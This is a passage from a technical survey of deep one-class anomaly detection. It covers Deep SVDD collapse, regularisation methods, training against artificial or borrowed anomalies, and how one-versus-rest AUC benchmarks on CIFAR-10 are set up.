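The scaling rule prevents complete collapse. If $\phi(x)=c$, then $\phi(2x)=2c$, so the network can't map both $x$ and $2x$ to a nonzero centre $c$. But it can still collapse on every input it actually receives. For example, if preprocessing gives every image the same nonzero average brightness, a fully connected layer can compute that average and use it as a bias.

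Networks that follow the rules can also collapse in practice. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) reports that standard Deep SVDD shrank to a single point at high learning rates, where each training step changes the weights by a large amount. At a low learning rate, a version with biases performed about as well as the standard one. The rules describe which solutions exist, but whether the network reaches them depends on the training procedure.

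### A closed sphere with an open region behind it

A sphere in the feature space is closed, but the set of inputs that land in it may not be. Suppose the network is linear, $\phi(x)=Wx$, and has fewer features than inputs. There is then some direction $v$ for which $Wv=0$, and for any number $t$

$$\phi(x+tv)=Wx+t\,Wv=\phi(x)$$

If the detector accepts $x$, it accepts every point on the line through $x$ in the direction of $v$. With three inputs and two features, the acceptance region is an infinite cylinder. Ruff and colleagues' MNIST network reduces 784 pixels to 32 features. With a linear map of that size, the input could move in at least 752 independent directions without changing the features.

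Training can also discard directions that it could have kept. Take normal data centred on (0, 1), with independent coordinates and a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. Let the network compute one feature, $w_1x+w_2y$, and put the centre at 1. The average squared distance is

$$4w_1^2+0.01w_2^2+(w_2-1)^2$$

Any weight on $x$ adds to the loss, so training sets $w_1$ to 0 and $w_2$ to 0.99. The detector then checks only whether $y$ is close to 1, so it accepts (1000, 1). More linear features wouldn't help, because each would learn some multiple of $y$. In the earlier example, PCA also accepted every point in an endless strip.

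A nonlinear network can avoid this. For example, four ReLU units without biases can compute $|x|+|y|$, and limiting that sum bounds both coordinates. But the loss doesn't favour such a feature over one that ignores $x$. For images, the cylinder ends at the edges of the pixel range.

### Empty space inside the sphere

Deep SVDD's loss depends only on how far the features are from the centre, not on how they are arranged around it. If half the normal features lie one unit to the left of the centre and half one unit to the right, a sphere that holds them all also accepts the empty space above and below. An anomaly whose features lie at the centre scores 0, so Deep SVDD ranks it as more normal than any of the training data.

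Xiao and colleagues found such a gap when they used Deep SVDD to reduce the six measurements in a thyroid dataset to two features. Much of the sphere was empty, but a smaller sphere would have left out many normal points.

Their alternative, restricted generative projection, trains an encoder $f$ to spread the features of normal data over a chosen shape, such as a ball or the surface of a sphere. A decoder $g$ has to rebuild each input from its features:

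$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathrm{MMD}^2(f(X),Z)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-g(f(x_i))\|^2$$

$X$ is the training data, and $Z$ is a random sample from the target shape. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two samples differ in distribution. The second term is needed because an encoder could spread its outputs perfectly over the target shape while discarding whatever distinguishes normal inputs from abnormal ones.

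The method uses no labelled anomalies. With the surface of a sphere as its target, it raised average AUC under the one-versus-rest protocol from Deep SVDD's 0.848 to 0.947 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and from 0.648 to 0.720 on CIFAR-10.

The even spacing can't fully explain the gain. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the reconstruction term with one that only matched the overall distribution of the inputs, the AUC on Fashion-MNIST fell to 0.80 or less, below Deep SVDD. The reported results also score inputs by their average distance to the nearest training features instead of their distance to a centre, which worked better on most classes. That score can reject points in gaps inside the sphere, so some of the gain may come from the score rather than the new training objective. Xiao and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ and the number of neighbours from class to class, and a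 user without anomalies couldn't compute an AUC to guide that choice.

### Adding noise to prevent collapse

Chong and colleagues tried two extra loss terms to prevent collapse in networks with biases and bounded activations. One adds a linear layer that must predict random binary labels from the features, with new labels at every step. The idea is that a network trained to separate examples can't map them all to one point. The other penalizes the network when the variance of the features within a batch falls below a threshold.

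The table shows average AUCs for a ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on other pictures. In the three "strokes" tests, unaltered images are normal, and copies with random coloured lines drawn on them are abnormal. VOC2012 contains photographs and WikiArt contains paintings.

| Version of Deep SVDD | CIFAR-10, one-versus-rest | CIFAR-10, strokes | VOC2012, strokes | WikiArt, strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
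| Standard, no biases | 0.679 | 0.857 | 0.702 | 0.840 |
| Biases | 0.677 | 0.851 | 0.765 | 0.834 |
| Biases and random labels | 0.686 | 0.913 | 0.788 | 0.842 |
| Biases and variance penalty | 0.676 | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.785 |

Random labels improved on the standard version in all four tests, but two of the gains were below 0.01. On the CIFAR-10 strokes, the gain was 0.056, which is smaller than the standard version's standard deviation between runs (0.071).

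Neither term rules out collapse. The best possible guess for a random label is 50%, and a collapsed network can make that guess too, so the noise can disturb the path to collapse without penalizing collapse itself. The variance term does penalize collapse at first, but Chong and colleagues divided its threshold by ten every three passes through the data. A small constant threshold did prevent collapse at high learning rates, but it could severely hinder the network from learning useful features.

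At high learning rates, both versions eventually collapsed, like the standard one, but the random labels still reduced the harm from raising the learning rate. On photographs cut into 64 shuffled blocks, the standard version's AUC fell from 0.761 to 0.580 as the learning rate rose a hundredfold, while the version with random labels fell from 0.784 to 0.654. These scores come from the best stage before the collapse, which Chong and colleagues picked using validation data that included anomalies, although neither extra term needs anomalies for training.

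### Making the network invertible

A normalizing flow is a network that one can run backwards to recover the input exactly. It can't collapse, because two different inputs never share an output. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) connects flows to Deep SVDD. If training pushes the features towards a Gaussian around $c$ with a variance of one half in each direction, the loss for an input is, up to a constant,

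$$\|\phi(x)-c\|^2-\ln|\det J_\phi(x)|$$

The first term comes from Deep SVDD. In the second, $|\det J_\phi(x)|$ is the factor by which the network scales volumes near $x$. Shrinking all $d$ features tenfold adds $2.3d$ to the loss, and shrinking them to a point would make the loss infinite.

If the flow maps the input space onto the whole feature space, it also removes the endless cylinder, because its inverse maps a closed ball to a bounded region. But that region has to be in one piece, so if the normal data form two separate clusters, the accepted region must include a bridge between them.

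### Holistic regularization

Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *HRN* (2020), give up the sphere. Their network has a single output $f(x)$, which should be high for normal inputs, and it needs no labelled anomalies. The loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(f(x))+\lambda\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^{n}$$

averaged over the normal data, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With the first term alone, the network can simply make $f$ enormous everywhere. The second term, which Hu and colleagues call holistic regularization, limits how steeply $f$ can change. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and $n$ to 12, so a gradient of length 0.5 costs almost nothing and one of length 2 costs 410. For a linear output $w\cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, and among all weight vectors of the same length, the one that points along $x$ gives the highest output. This discourages the network from relying on a few features.

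HRN can also collapse if the network has biases. The network can then output a very large constant, which has zero gradient and also makes the first term of the loss practically zero. The formula that Hu and colleagues analyse has no biases, so it avoids this problem.

HRN also scales every input to length 1 before the network receives it. This matters at least as much as the regularization in the results, which are average AUCs under the one-versus-rest protocol:

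| Version | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term only | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.809 | 0.761 | 0.553 |
| With gradient penalty and scaling (HRN) | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.713 |
| With ordinary weight penalty and scaling | 0.914 | 0.901 | 0.667 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.848 | 0.648 |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty added only 0.027, while the scaling added another 0.160. The scaling also maps an input and the same input multiplied by 1,000 to the same point, so HRN accepts unbounded cones in the original space. That may be harmless for images, where multiplying all the pixel values mostly changes the exposure, but not for temperatures or pressures.

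Hu and colleagues chose their two settings on MNIST and used them unchanged on the other datasets, which is a fairer test than tuning on each one. HRN also performed quite well when trained on contaminated data. With abnormal images mixed in at a ratio of 20%, its AUC fell to 0.927 on MNIST, 0.908 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.704 on CIFAR-10.

### Labelled anomalies and a margin

The maximum-margin version in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does need labelled anomalies. It uses two spheres with the same centre. The features of normal points should lie within radius $R$, and those of known anomalies beyond $\sqrt{R^2+\rho^2}$. Training minimizes $R^2-\nu\rho^2$ plus penalties for points on the wrong side, so it shrinks the inner sphere and widens the gap.

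This makes collapse a bad solution. If every input lands on the centre and $R=0$, each known anomaly is inside the outer sphere by the full $\rho^2$. With the settings that Yang and colleagues tried, the penalty for this always exceeds the $\nu\rho^2$ gained from the gap, so the total can't fall below zero, whereas a network that keeps the anomalies far enough away gets a negative total.

The method can also learn the centre, because

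$$\|\phi(x)-c\|^2-R^2=\|\phi(x)\|^2+w\cdot\phi(x)+b,\qquad w=-2c,\quad b=\|c\|^2-R^2$$

The centre $c$ and the radius therefore become the weights and bias of a final layer, and training adjusts them along with the network's other parameters. Yang and colleagues fix the length of $c$ at 1.

They report average AUCs of 0.997 on MNIST, 0.965 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.834 on CIFAR-10. The best methods without labelled anomalies reached 0.925 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.738 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, one of these methods, DROCC, scored slightly higher than the maximum-margin version by training against artificial anomalies. The maximum-margin version also trained on a random 10% of the abnormal data, drawn from the same classes as the test anomalies, so the results don't show how well it handles unfamiliar anomalies. Baselines also vary between papers. Yang and colleagues give Deep SVDD an AUC of 0.903 on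 Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.848 in the HRN paper.

Even a few labelled anomalies can help more than changing the regularization. In experiments by Chong and colleagues, a version of Deep SVDD that also trained on anomalies from one of the nine abnormal CIFAR-10 classes scored 0.809, up from 0.679. Adding random labels to that version raised the score only to 0.812.

### One sphere for each normal class

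*Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a multi-sphere version that needs class labels for the normal data but no anomalies. The network learns a centre and a radius for each normal class. Each sphere should contain the members of its own class and exclude those of the other normal classes. The anomaly score is the lowest value of squared distance minus squared radius over all the spheres.

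With two CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the other eight as abnormal, the average AUC over five pairs of classes was 0.903. The best rival method averaged 0.700, and Deep SVDD averaged 0.521. However, the reported figure averages a separate AUC for each normal class against the rest, which favours a method trained to tell the normal classes apart.

The loss still permits collapse. The network can map every input to a single point, with all the centres at that point and all the radii zero. Every input then lies exactly on the boundary of every sphere, so no penalty applies and the loss is zero apart from weight decay. A solution that keeps the classes apart can at best match this loss.

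A small experiment in the same paper shows a less complete failure. The normal data were four clusters of points in the plane, and the anomalies formed an arc near one of them. A linear network kept the arc largely separate from the clusters. A deeper network reduced the average radius of the spheres from 0.644 to 0.289 and assigned 97% of the normal points to the right class, but its AUC for detecting the arc was only 0.578. It had folded the arc towards the normal clusters, so the spheres contained more anomalies even though they were smaller.

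## Training against artificial abnormal data

Several of the losses in the previous section involve only normal data, so a network can minimize them by giving every input the same output. Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2019), in *Deep One-Class Classification Using Intra-Class Splitting*, trained an ordinary image network solely to label the training images as normal, with no protection against this constant output. Its AUC averaged 0.525 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes under the one-versus-rest protocol, barely above chance.

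If the training set also contains abnormal examples, a constant output can't be correct for both classes. A program can generate such examples, and any two-class method can then learn to tell them from the normal data. The hard part is deciding where to place the generated examples.

### Separating normal data from noise

The simplest choice is noise spread evenly over a box around the data. Steinwart and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier for separating normal data from such noise accepts exactly a density level set, the ideal acceptance region defined earlier.

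Suppose a share $s$ of the training examples is normal and the rest is noise, and let $h(x)$ be the density of the normal data divided by the density of the noise. By Bayes' rule, an example at $x$ is normal with probability

$$P(\text{normal}\mid x)=\frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x)+1-s}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $h(x)>(1-s)/s$, so the number of noise points per normal example sets the cut-off. Some noise points fall among the normal data and are wrongly labelled, but this does no harm in theory, because normal examples outnumber them wherever the density is above the cut-off.

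For example, suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the noise is spread evenly from −5 to 5, where its density is 0.1. With equal numbers of both, the best classifier accepts every input where the density of the normal data exceeds 0.1, which is the interval from −1.66 to 1.66. Its false alarm rate is about 10%. With 584 noise points for every 1,000 normal examples, the interval widens to −1.96 to 1.96 and the false alarm rate falls to 5%. If the noise covers −50 to 50 instead, the same interval requires 5,840 noise points for every 1,000 normal examples.

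In *Density Level Detection is Classification*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel compared an SVM trained this way with the one-class SVM. One test used 16 months of network traffic from a single computer, with 12 features for each hour. They trained on 4,000 hours of traffic and 10,000 noise points, and the SVM trained against noise had a lower error at every cut-off they tried. On artificial data in ten dimensions, it did better at low cut-offs, by a wide margin when the data formed two clusters. But they measured the error on held-out normal data and fresh uniform noise. This error therefore measures how closely each method matched the level set, which may differ from how many intrusions it would catch.

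### Why uniform noise fails in high dimensions

The theorem holds in any number of dimensions, but it assumes enough noise to reveal where the boundary should be. A ball that touches every side of a $d$-dimensional cube fills this share of it:

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

For even $d$, $\Gamma(d/2+1)$ is the factorial of $d/2$. This gives the shares mentioned earlier, 0.25% in ten dimensions and 0.0000025% in twenty.

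Suppose noise points are drawn uniformly from a twenty-dimensional cube, and the normal data fill a ball with half the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. A classifier that accepts the whole larger ball accepts a region about a million times too large, since halving the radius divides the volume by $2^{20}$. Yet of a million noise points, an average of only 0.025 would land in the larger ball. About 98% of the time, none would land there, and the mistake would go undetected.

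Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* that one advantage of the empty space is that uniform noise almost never lands on normal data, so hardly any noise points have the wrong label. But so few points constrain the boundary that different samples of noise lead to very different classifiers. The problem is worse for images, where each pixel is a dimension. A network can also separate photographs from random static without learning anything about what the photographs show.

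### Treating unusual normal examples as abnormal

Schlachter and colleagues use part of the normal data, rather than noise, as a stand-in for anomalies, a method they call intra-class splitting. They first train an autoencoder on all the normal images and measure how closely each reconstruction resembles the original. They then label the 10% of images with the worst reconstructions "abnormal" and train a second network to separate them from the rest.

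Training with two labels alone doesn't force the network to learn a boundary that surrounds the typical examples. If all the unusual examples had similar features, a flat boundary could separate them from the typical ones without enclosing the typical ones on the other side. The method therefore adds rules that typical examples should have similar features, while each unusual example should be far from all other examples, typical or unusual. Spreading out the unusual examples is meant to make them surround the typical ones, but nothing guarantees that they do so on every side.

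These are the average AUCs with and without each step:

| Version | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 0.774 | 0.744 | 0.525 |
| Splitting, two labels only | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.625 |
| Splitting and distance rules | 0.942 | 0.911 | 0.693 |

Splitting accounts for most of the improvement, even though the stand-ins are real members of the normal class. But a network that learned its labels perfectly would reject about a tenth of normal inputs at its built-in threshold. Schlachter and colleagues found that 10% was about the best share of normal data to use as stand-ins on all three datasets, but they compared shares by AUC, which requires anomalies. They attributed a weak result on the digit 4, where the method scored 0.865 and Deep SVDD 0.949, to not tuning this share.

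### DROCC: searching for hard examples

Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *DROCC*, look for artificial examples that the current network gets wrong. They assume that normal data lie on a thin surface in the input space, such as a curve in the plane, and that the training examples cover the surface well. Nearly every point a short distance from a normal example is then abnormal. The training objective is

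$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\|\theta\|^2+\sum_{i}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i),1)+w\max_{r\le\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|\le\gamma r}\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),-1)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$ whose output is high for normal inputs, and $\ell$ is the usual two-class loss, with label 1 for normal and −1 for abnormal. For each normal example $x_i$, the maximum is the loss on the worst mistake at a distance between $r$ and $\gamma r$ from $x_i$, and $w$ is the weight on these losses.

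Training starts with some batches of normal data alone. After that, each step adds random noise to every normal example in the batch, then moves each resulting point several times in the direction that makes the network more confident that the point is normal. After each move, the algorithm returns the point to the shell if it has left it. With $r=5$ and $\gamma=2$, for instance, a point at distance 3 from its normal example is moved out to distance 5, and one at distance 14 is moved in to distance 10. The network then trains on the final points as abnormal examples. A network that has collapsed to a constant output would misclassify either these points or the normal data.

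In the original definition, an artificial example had to be at least $r$ away from every training example. Checking this is slow, so Goyal and colleagues only enforce the distance from the example where the search began. A search that starts at one normal example can therefore end at another. If the normal readings are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and $r$ is 0.8, the shell around 1 contains the reading at 2. The search tends towards such points because it looks for inputs that the network scores as normal. Goyal and colleagues report that this didn't happen in practice, but keep $w$ at 1 or below as a precaution.

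If the network rejects every point at a distance between $r$ and $\gamma r$ from the nearest normal example, the region that contains the normal data must be closed, because any path out of it crosses a rejected zone. But the algorithm never tests points farther away than $\gamma r$, so the network may still accept separate areas far from the data.

The radius acts much like the kernel width in a one-class SVM, and is just as hard to choose without anomalies. Goyal and colleagues suggest values near $\sqrt d/2$ for $d$ standardized features, which gives 5 for 100 features. On points from a sine wave in the plane, DROCC learned a narrow band along the curve, while the one-class SVM and Deep SVDD fitted it poorly. When Goyal and colleagues added eight coordinates of pure noise, the normal points moved apart and they had to increase the radius to about 3.2. DROCC's boundary then became as inaccurate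 as the other two methods' boundaries.

The original DROCC paper reported an average AUC of 0.742 on CIFAR-10, with settings that, according to Béthune and colleagues, were tuned separately for each class. Such tuning also improved their own method considerably, but they left those results out of their main comparison because they agreed with recent criticism of the practice.

### Covering every direction

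A search near the data can still miss part of the boundary. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an input can leave the normal data. It can move off the surface on which the data lie, like an image of a digit with specks in the background, or it can stay on the surface and move past its edge, like a smoothly drawn shape that is no longer quite a digit.

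They generate both kinds with a variational autoencoder trained on all the known classes. To move an image off the surface, they use the decoder's derivatives to find the small changes that would keep it on the surface, then move it at right angles to all of them. To go past the edge, they decode points just outside the region containing 95% of a class's training codes. They then train a classifier on the known classes plus one extra class for all the artificial images.

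MNIST images have 784 pixels and the codes have 8 numbers, which leaves 776 independent directions off the surface. Covering all these directions around every training image would take an enormous number of examples. Vernekar and colleagues used only a few and judged from the detection results that these were enough.

The results varied from test to test. With the MNIST digits 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as out-of-distribution, training with artificial examples gave an AUC of 0.938. This was no improvement on an ordinary classifier that rejected inputs when its confidence was low, which scored 0.942. On the same split of Fashion-MNIST, the artificial examples raised the AUC from 0.801 to 0.925.

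Vernekar and colleagues also tested an earlier method that trains a generative adversarial network to produce examples near the boundary. In a three-dimensional toy problem, the network placed its examples close to the known classes but left parts of the boundary uncovered. The training loss favors examples in uncertain areas but does not require them to cover all such areas.

### OCSDF: a score that measures distance

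Béthune and colleagues' method, One Class Signed Distance Function (OCSDF), starts with uniform noise and moves it towards the current boundary. The network's output $f(x)$ should be the distance from $x$ to the edge of the normal data, positive inside and negative outside. If the normal data fill the interval from −1 to 1, the ideal output is 1 at 0, 0.5 at 0.5 and −2 at 3. Higher values mean more normal, so the anomaly score is $-f(x)$. Unlike the score of a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, this score keeps rising as an input moves away from the data.

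The method depends on a limit on how fast the output can change:

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\|x-z\|$$

A function that obeys this rule is called 1-Lipschitz. Béthune and colleagues enforce it through the architecture. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they don't stretch distances, and the activation function sorts its inputs in groups instead of setting some to zero. For an example with label $y$, which is 1 for normal data and −1 for artificial examples, the loss is

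$$\lambda\max(0,\;m-y f(x))-y f(x)$$

The first term penalizes examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin $m$ of it. The second rewards higher outputs for normal examples and lower outputs for artificial ones. An ordinary network could widen this gap without limit, but a 1-Lipschitz network's outputs for two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between the inputs. Béthune and colleagues proved that the best such function is the signed distance, up to a shift of $m$, if the artificial examples fill the rest of the box and leave only a narrow gap around the normal data.

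To produce artificial examples, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. Draw a random point $z$ from the box and a random number $\eta$ between 0 and 1.
2. Move the point towards the place where the network's output is $-\epsilon$, just outside the current boundary:

$$z\leftarrow z-\frac{\eta}{T}\,\frac{f(z)+\epsilon}{\|\nabla f(z)\|^2}\,\nabla f(z)$$

3. If the point has left the box, move it back in.
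4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been $T$ moves, usually fewer than 16.
5. Train the network briefly on normal data and the moved points, then start again with new random points.

With a slope of 1, an output of −2 at $z$ and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the full correction is 1.9, and each move covers a fraction $\eta/T$ of it. Because $\eta$ varies, some points stop far out and others come close to the boundary. The artificial examples therefore cover the space between the box and the data, which DROCC leaves untested. For tabular data, each side of the box is ten standard deviations long, and the detector automatically rejects anything outside it.

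Béthune and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on the same kind of examples had difficulty learning a meaningful boundary. Its output changed up to 27 times as fast as its input on the easiest toy dataset and more than 1,400 times as fast on the hardest.

### What the certificate guarantees

The limit on slope also gives a guarantee against deliberate changes to an input. If an attacker moves an input by a distance of at most $r$, its score changes by at most $r$. Moving both inputs in a pair of one normal and one abnormal input can therefore narrow the gap between their scores by at most $2r$. The certified AUC counts only the pairs in which the abnormal input's anomaly score is more than $2r$ higher, so no attack of that size can reduce the AUC below the certified value.

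In the earlier AUC example, the normal inputs scored 1, 2 and 4 and the abnormal ones 3 and 5, which gave an AUC of 5/6. If the scores came from a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified AUC at a radius of 0.6 would be 3/6, because the abnormal score exceeds the normal one by more than 1.2 in only three of the six pairs.

Béthune and colleagues report these averages under the one-versus-rest protocol:

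| Radius of the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary AUC) | 0.955 | 0.574 |
| 8/255 | 0.932 | 0.531 |
| 16/255 | 0.899 | 0.488 |
| 36/255 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| 72/255 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

The radius is the total length of the change over all pixels, so even the largest radius is small. A radius of 72/255 lets an attacker change every pixel of an MNIST image by about 1% of the full brightness range. The averages also hide large differences between digits. At this radius, the certified AUC is 0.962 for digit 0 and 0.141 for digit 2. These are lower bounds, so a real attack may do less damage, but the guarantee for digit 2 is of little use.

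On CIFAR-10, OCSDF's ordinary AUC was lower than Deep SVDD's 0.648. On a harder test, with photographs of cats as normal and dogs as abnormal, its AUC barely exceeded 0.55. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to distance in pixel space, which is a poor measure of what a picture shows. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in almost every pixel if the cat moves, while a cat and a dog in the same pose against the same background may differ in far fewer. A network can therefore learn this distance correctly and still fail to detect dogs as abnormal.

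On 19 tabular datasets, OCSDF had an average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods, compared with 4.5 for the isolation forest. The training data included unlabelled anomalies, so this wasn't a one-class test. For each dataset, Béthune and colleagues reported the best result from four margins.

### Changing features instead of pixels

Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, create their artificial examples from the features of a pretrained image network. Their method, PLUME, leaves that network unchanged. For each normal feature vector $x$, a second network produces two vectors, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and combines them with $x$ to make an artificial anomaly:

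$$\tilde x=(I+\alpha\beta^\top)x=x+(\beta\cdot x)\,\alpha$$

The product $\beta\cdot x$ is a single number, so the formula moves $x$ along $\alpha$ by an amount that depends on $x$. A penalty pulls $\beta$ towards zero, which keeps the artificial examples close to the normal ones. A small classifier learns to separate the two groups. Another loss term makes the classifier's internal features similar for normal examples and different for artificial ones.

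The same penalty pulls every entry of $\alpha$ towards 1. If the entries get close to 1, each artificial example is a normal point with almost the same amount added to every feature. These examples can't surround the normal data, because those made from any given normal point all lie close to one line through it. Hermary and colleagues don't report how close $\alpha$ comes to this limit, so it's unclear how much this matters.

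PLUME's average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.845, compared with 0.751 for PLAD, an earlier method that learns to perturb the images themselves. Much of the gain came from the pretrained features. Without the extra loss term, adding Gaussian noise to those features already gave 0.775, and PLUME's learned perturbation gave 0.768. With the extra term, the learned perturbation gave 0.834. Reaching 0.845 required choosing the penalty's weight separately for each class. Hermary and colleagues also kept the version of the network with the best validation AUC, which requires anomalies.

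They avoided editing images because methods that do so can depend on how the photographs are oriented. The strongest methods on CIFAR-10 often use rotated copies of normal images, either as artificial anomalies or in a task where the network must recognize the rotation. This works because photographs of cars and animals are nearly always upright. Goyal and colleagues had tested this dependence by adding flipped and slightly rotated images to CIFAR-10. The average AUC of GeoTrans, which learns to recognize transformations, fell from 0.860 to 0.691, while DROCC's fell from 0.742 to 0.716.

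Hermary and colleagues then used images of objects in orbit, which have no usual upright orientation. With ten kinds of satellite as normal and debris as abnormal, PLUME had an AUC of 0.77 and PLAD had 0.69.

### Outlier exposure: borrowing real images

A detector can train against real images from other sources instead of invented anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 and called it outlier exposure. For instance, a detector for airplanes can train on photographs of airplanes and a large collection of random pictures from the internet.

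Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2018), in *One-Class Feature Learning Using Intra-Class Splitting*, had already objected to a similar use of other datasets for learning features. They argued that the boundary will be too loose if the borrowed classes don't represent the real anomalies. The theorem by Steinwart and colleagues explains why, since a classifier trained against borrowed images accepts an input if the normal density is high compared with the density of the borrowed images. It can therefore accept inputs that are very rare among normal data where borrowed images are also very rare.

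This weakness hardly shows on photographs of everyday objects. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary two-class network to separate normal images from photographs in another collection, after removing the CIFAR images from that collection. The network's AUC was 0.961 on CIFAR-10 and 0.977 on 30 ImageNet classes, compared with 0.959 and 0.973 for a version that puts normal features inside a sphere. The ordinary network did slightly better even though its boundary is a flat plane in feature space and need not enclose anything.

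The networks also did not need many borrowed images. On ImageNet, about 256 were enough for the ordinary network to beat the best earlier method without borrowed images, which had scored 0.916. With very few, the sphere worked better. Liznerski and colleagues also tried training with a single borrowed image, searching for the one that gave the highest test AUC. On CIFAR-10, the best image gave 0.777 for the sphere and 0.699 for the plane. But the wrong image could do serious harm. On ten ImageNet classes, the worst one gave the plane an AUC of 0.263.

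Training on borrowed photographs has an advantage in these tests because the anomalies are also photographs of everyday objects. On MVTec-AD, a collection of images of manufactured objects with small defects, the plane scored 0.66 and the sphere about 0.70, while the best method at the time scored about 0.99. Adding more borrowed photographs made little difference, because a classifier learns almost nothing about scratches on screws from pictures of trucks. This supports the objection that the boundary only fits the borrowed kind of anomaly. Some of the best methods on MVTec-AD do train with artificial anomalies, but those anomalies are designed for detecting defects.

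Outlier exposure now adds little to pretrained models on ordinary photographs. Liznerski and colleagues found that CLIP reached an AUC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10 without any training on the task, and 0.996 after training against borrowed images. On MNIST, where CLIP alone reached only 0.590, training against handwritten letters raised the AUC to 0.960. Letters are a good substitute for the anomalies in this test, which are the other digits, but an engineer who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't choose a substitute this way.

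### Mixing known and synthetic anomalies

Known anomalies can have the same weakness as borrowed ones, and adding uniform noise is one way to correct it. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure. The classifier may accept a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low, because such a reading is rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the known abnormal ones.

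Suppose healthy readings follow a standard Gaussian, and known abnormal readings have the same spread but centre on 4. With equal numbers of both, the best classifier accepts everything below 2. It accepts even −5, because the density of healthy readings there is more than a trillion times that of the known anomalies. Replacing half the abnormal examples with noise spread evenly from −10 to 10 shrinks the accepted region to an interval from about −2.35 to 2.01. The noise adds a boundary on the left and hardly moves the one on the right, which the known anomalies still determine.

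In general, if $h_-$ is the density of the known anomalies relative to uniform noise and $q$ is their share of the abnormal examples, the mixed abnormal class has the relative density

$$h_2(x)=q\,h_-(x)+(1-q)$$

This never falls below $1-q$, so an input can't be classified as normal merely because known anomalies are rare near it. With $q=0$, the formula gives the original method of training against noise alone.

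Lau and colleagues identify a second problem, which arises when the normal data and known anomalies touch without overlapping. The function that the network has to learn then jumps from 1 to −1 at the border. A continuous network can't approximate such a jump closely everywhere, and the usual bound on its classification error becomes useless. Adding noise removes the jump if the densities of both groups are continuous. For a class of ReLU networks, they prove that the error then approaches its minimum at the best possible rate. Without noise, the network may still classify well despite the useless bound, since it only needs to get the sign right.

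In their experiments on five real-world datasets, adding synthetic anomalies consistently improved results. It could improve detection of both the kinds of anomaly seen in training and new kinds, and it also helped other classification-based detectors. But adding too many obscures the known anomalies and mislabels normal regions as abnormal, so the theory includes a recommended number. Too many random anomalies may also explain the lower scores in the 2023 network-attack experiments described earlier.

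Uniform noise also leaves most of a high-dimensional space untested. Goyal and colleagues instead combined DROCC's search with known anomalies in a version called DROCC–LF, which uses the anomalies to learn which features matter and measures distance mainly along those features. When they repeated the sine wave test with eight noisy coordinates, DROCC–LF recovered an almost ideal boundary.

They also trained detectors with the digit 0 as normal and the digit 1 as a known anomaly, then tested them with a new kind of anomaly, zeros with half their pixels masked at random. When 3% of anomalies were allowed through, an ordinary two-class network accepted only 54% of the intact zeros. Adding DROCC's search raised this to 98.2%, and also using the learned distance raised it to 99.4%.

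## How AUC comparisons between detectors are set up

Most of the image AUCs in the previous sections come from the one-versus-rest protocol. Small choices in the set-up can change which detector has the highest AUC.

### A one-versus-rest test on CIFAR-10

When Ruff and colleagues introduced Deep SVDD in 2018, they tested it on the CIFAR-10 photographs like this:

1. Choose one of the ten classes, such as ships, as normal.
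2. Train the detector on the 5,000 ship images in the training set and nothing else.
3. Score all 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show ships and 9,000 show something else.
4. Compute the AUC over the 9 million pairs of one ship and one other image.
5. Repeat the run with ten random seeds, which change things like the network's starting weights, and average the results.
6. Do the same with each of the other nine classes as normal, then average over the classes.

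The MNIST tests used the same setup, with about 6,000 training images per digit. The table lists results for Deep SVDD (the one-class version, without a radius), a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, a kernel density estimate and an isolation forest.

| Normal class | Deep SVDD | One-class SVM | Kernel density estimate | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.612 | 0.601 |
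| Automobile | 0.659 | 0.638 | 0.640 | 0.508 |
| Bird | 0.508 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.492 |
| Cat | 0.591 | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.551 |
| Deer | 0.609 | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.498 |
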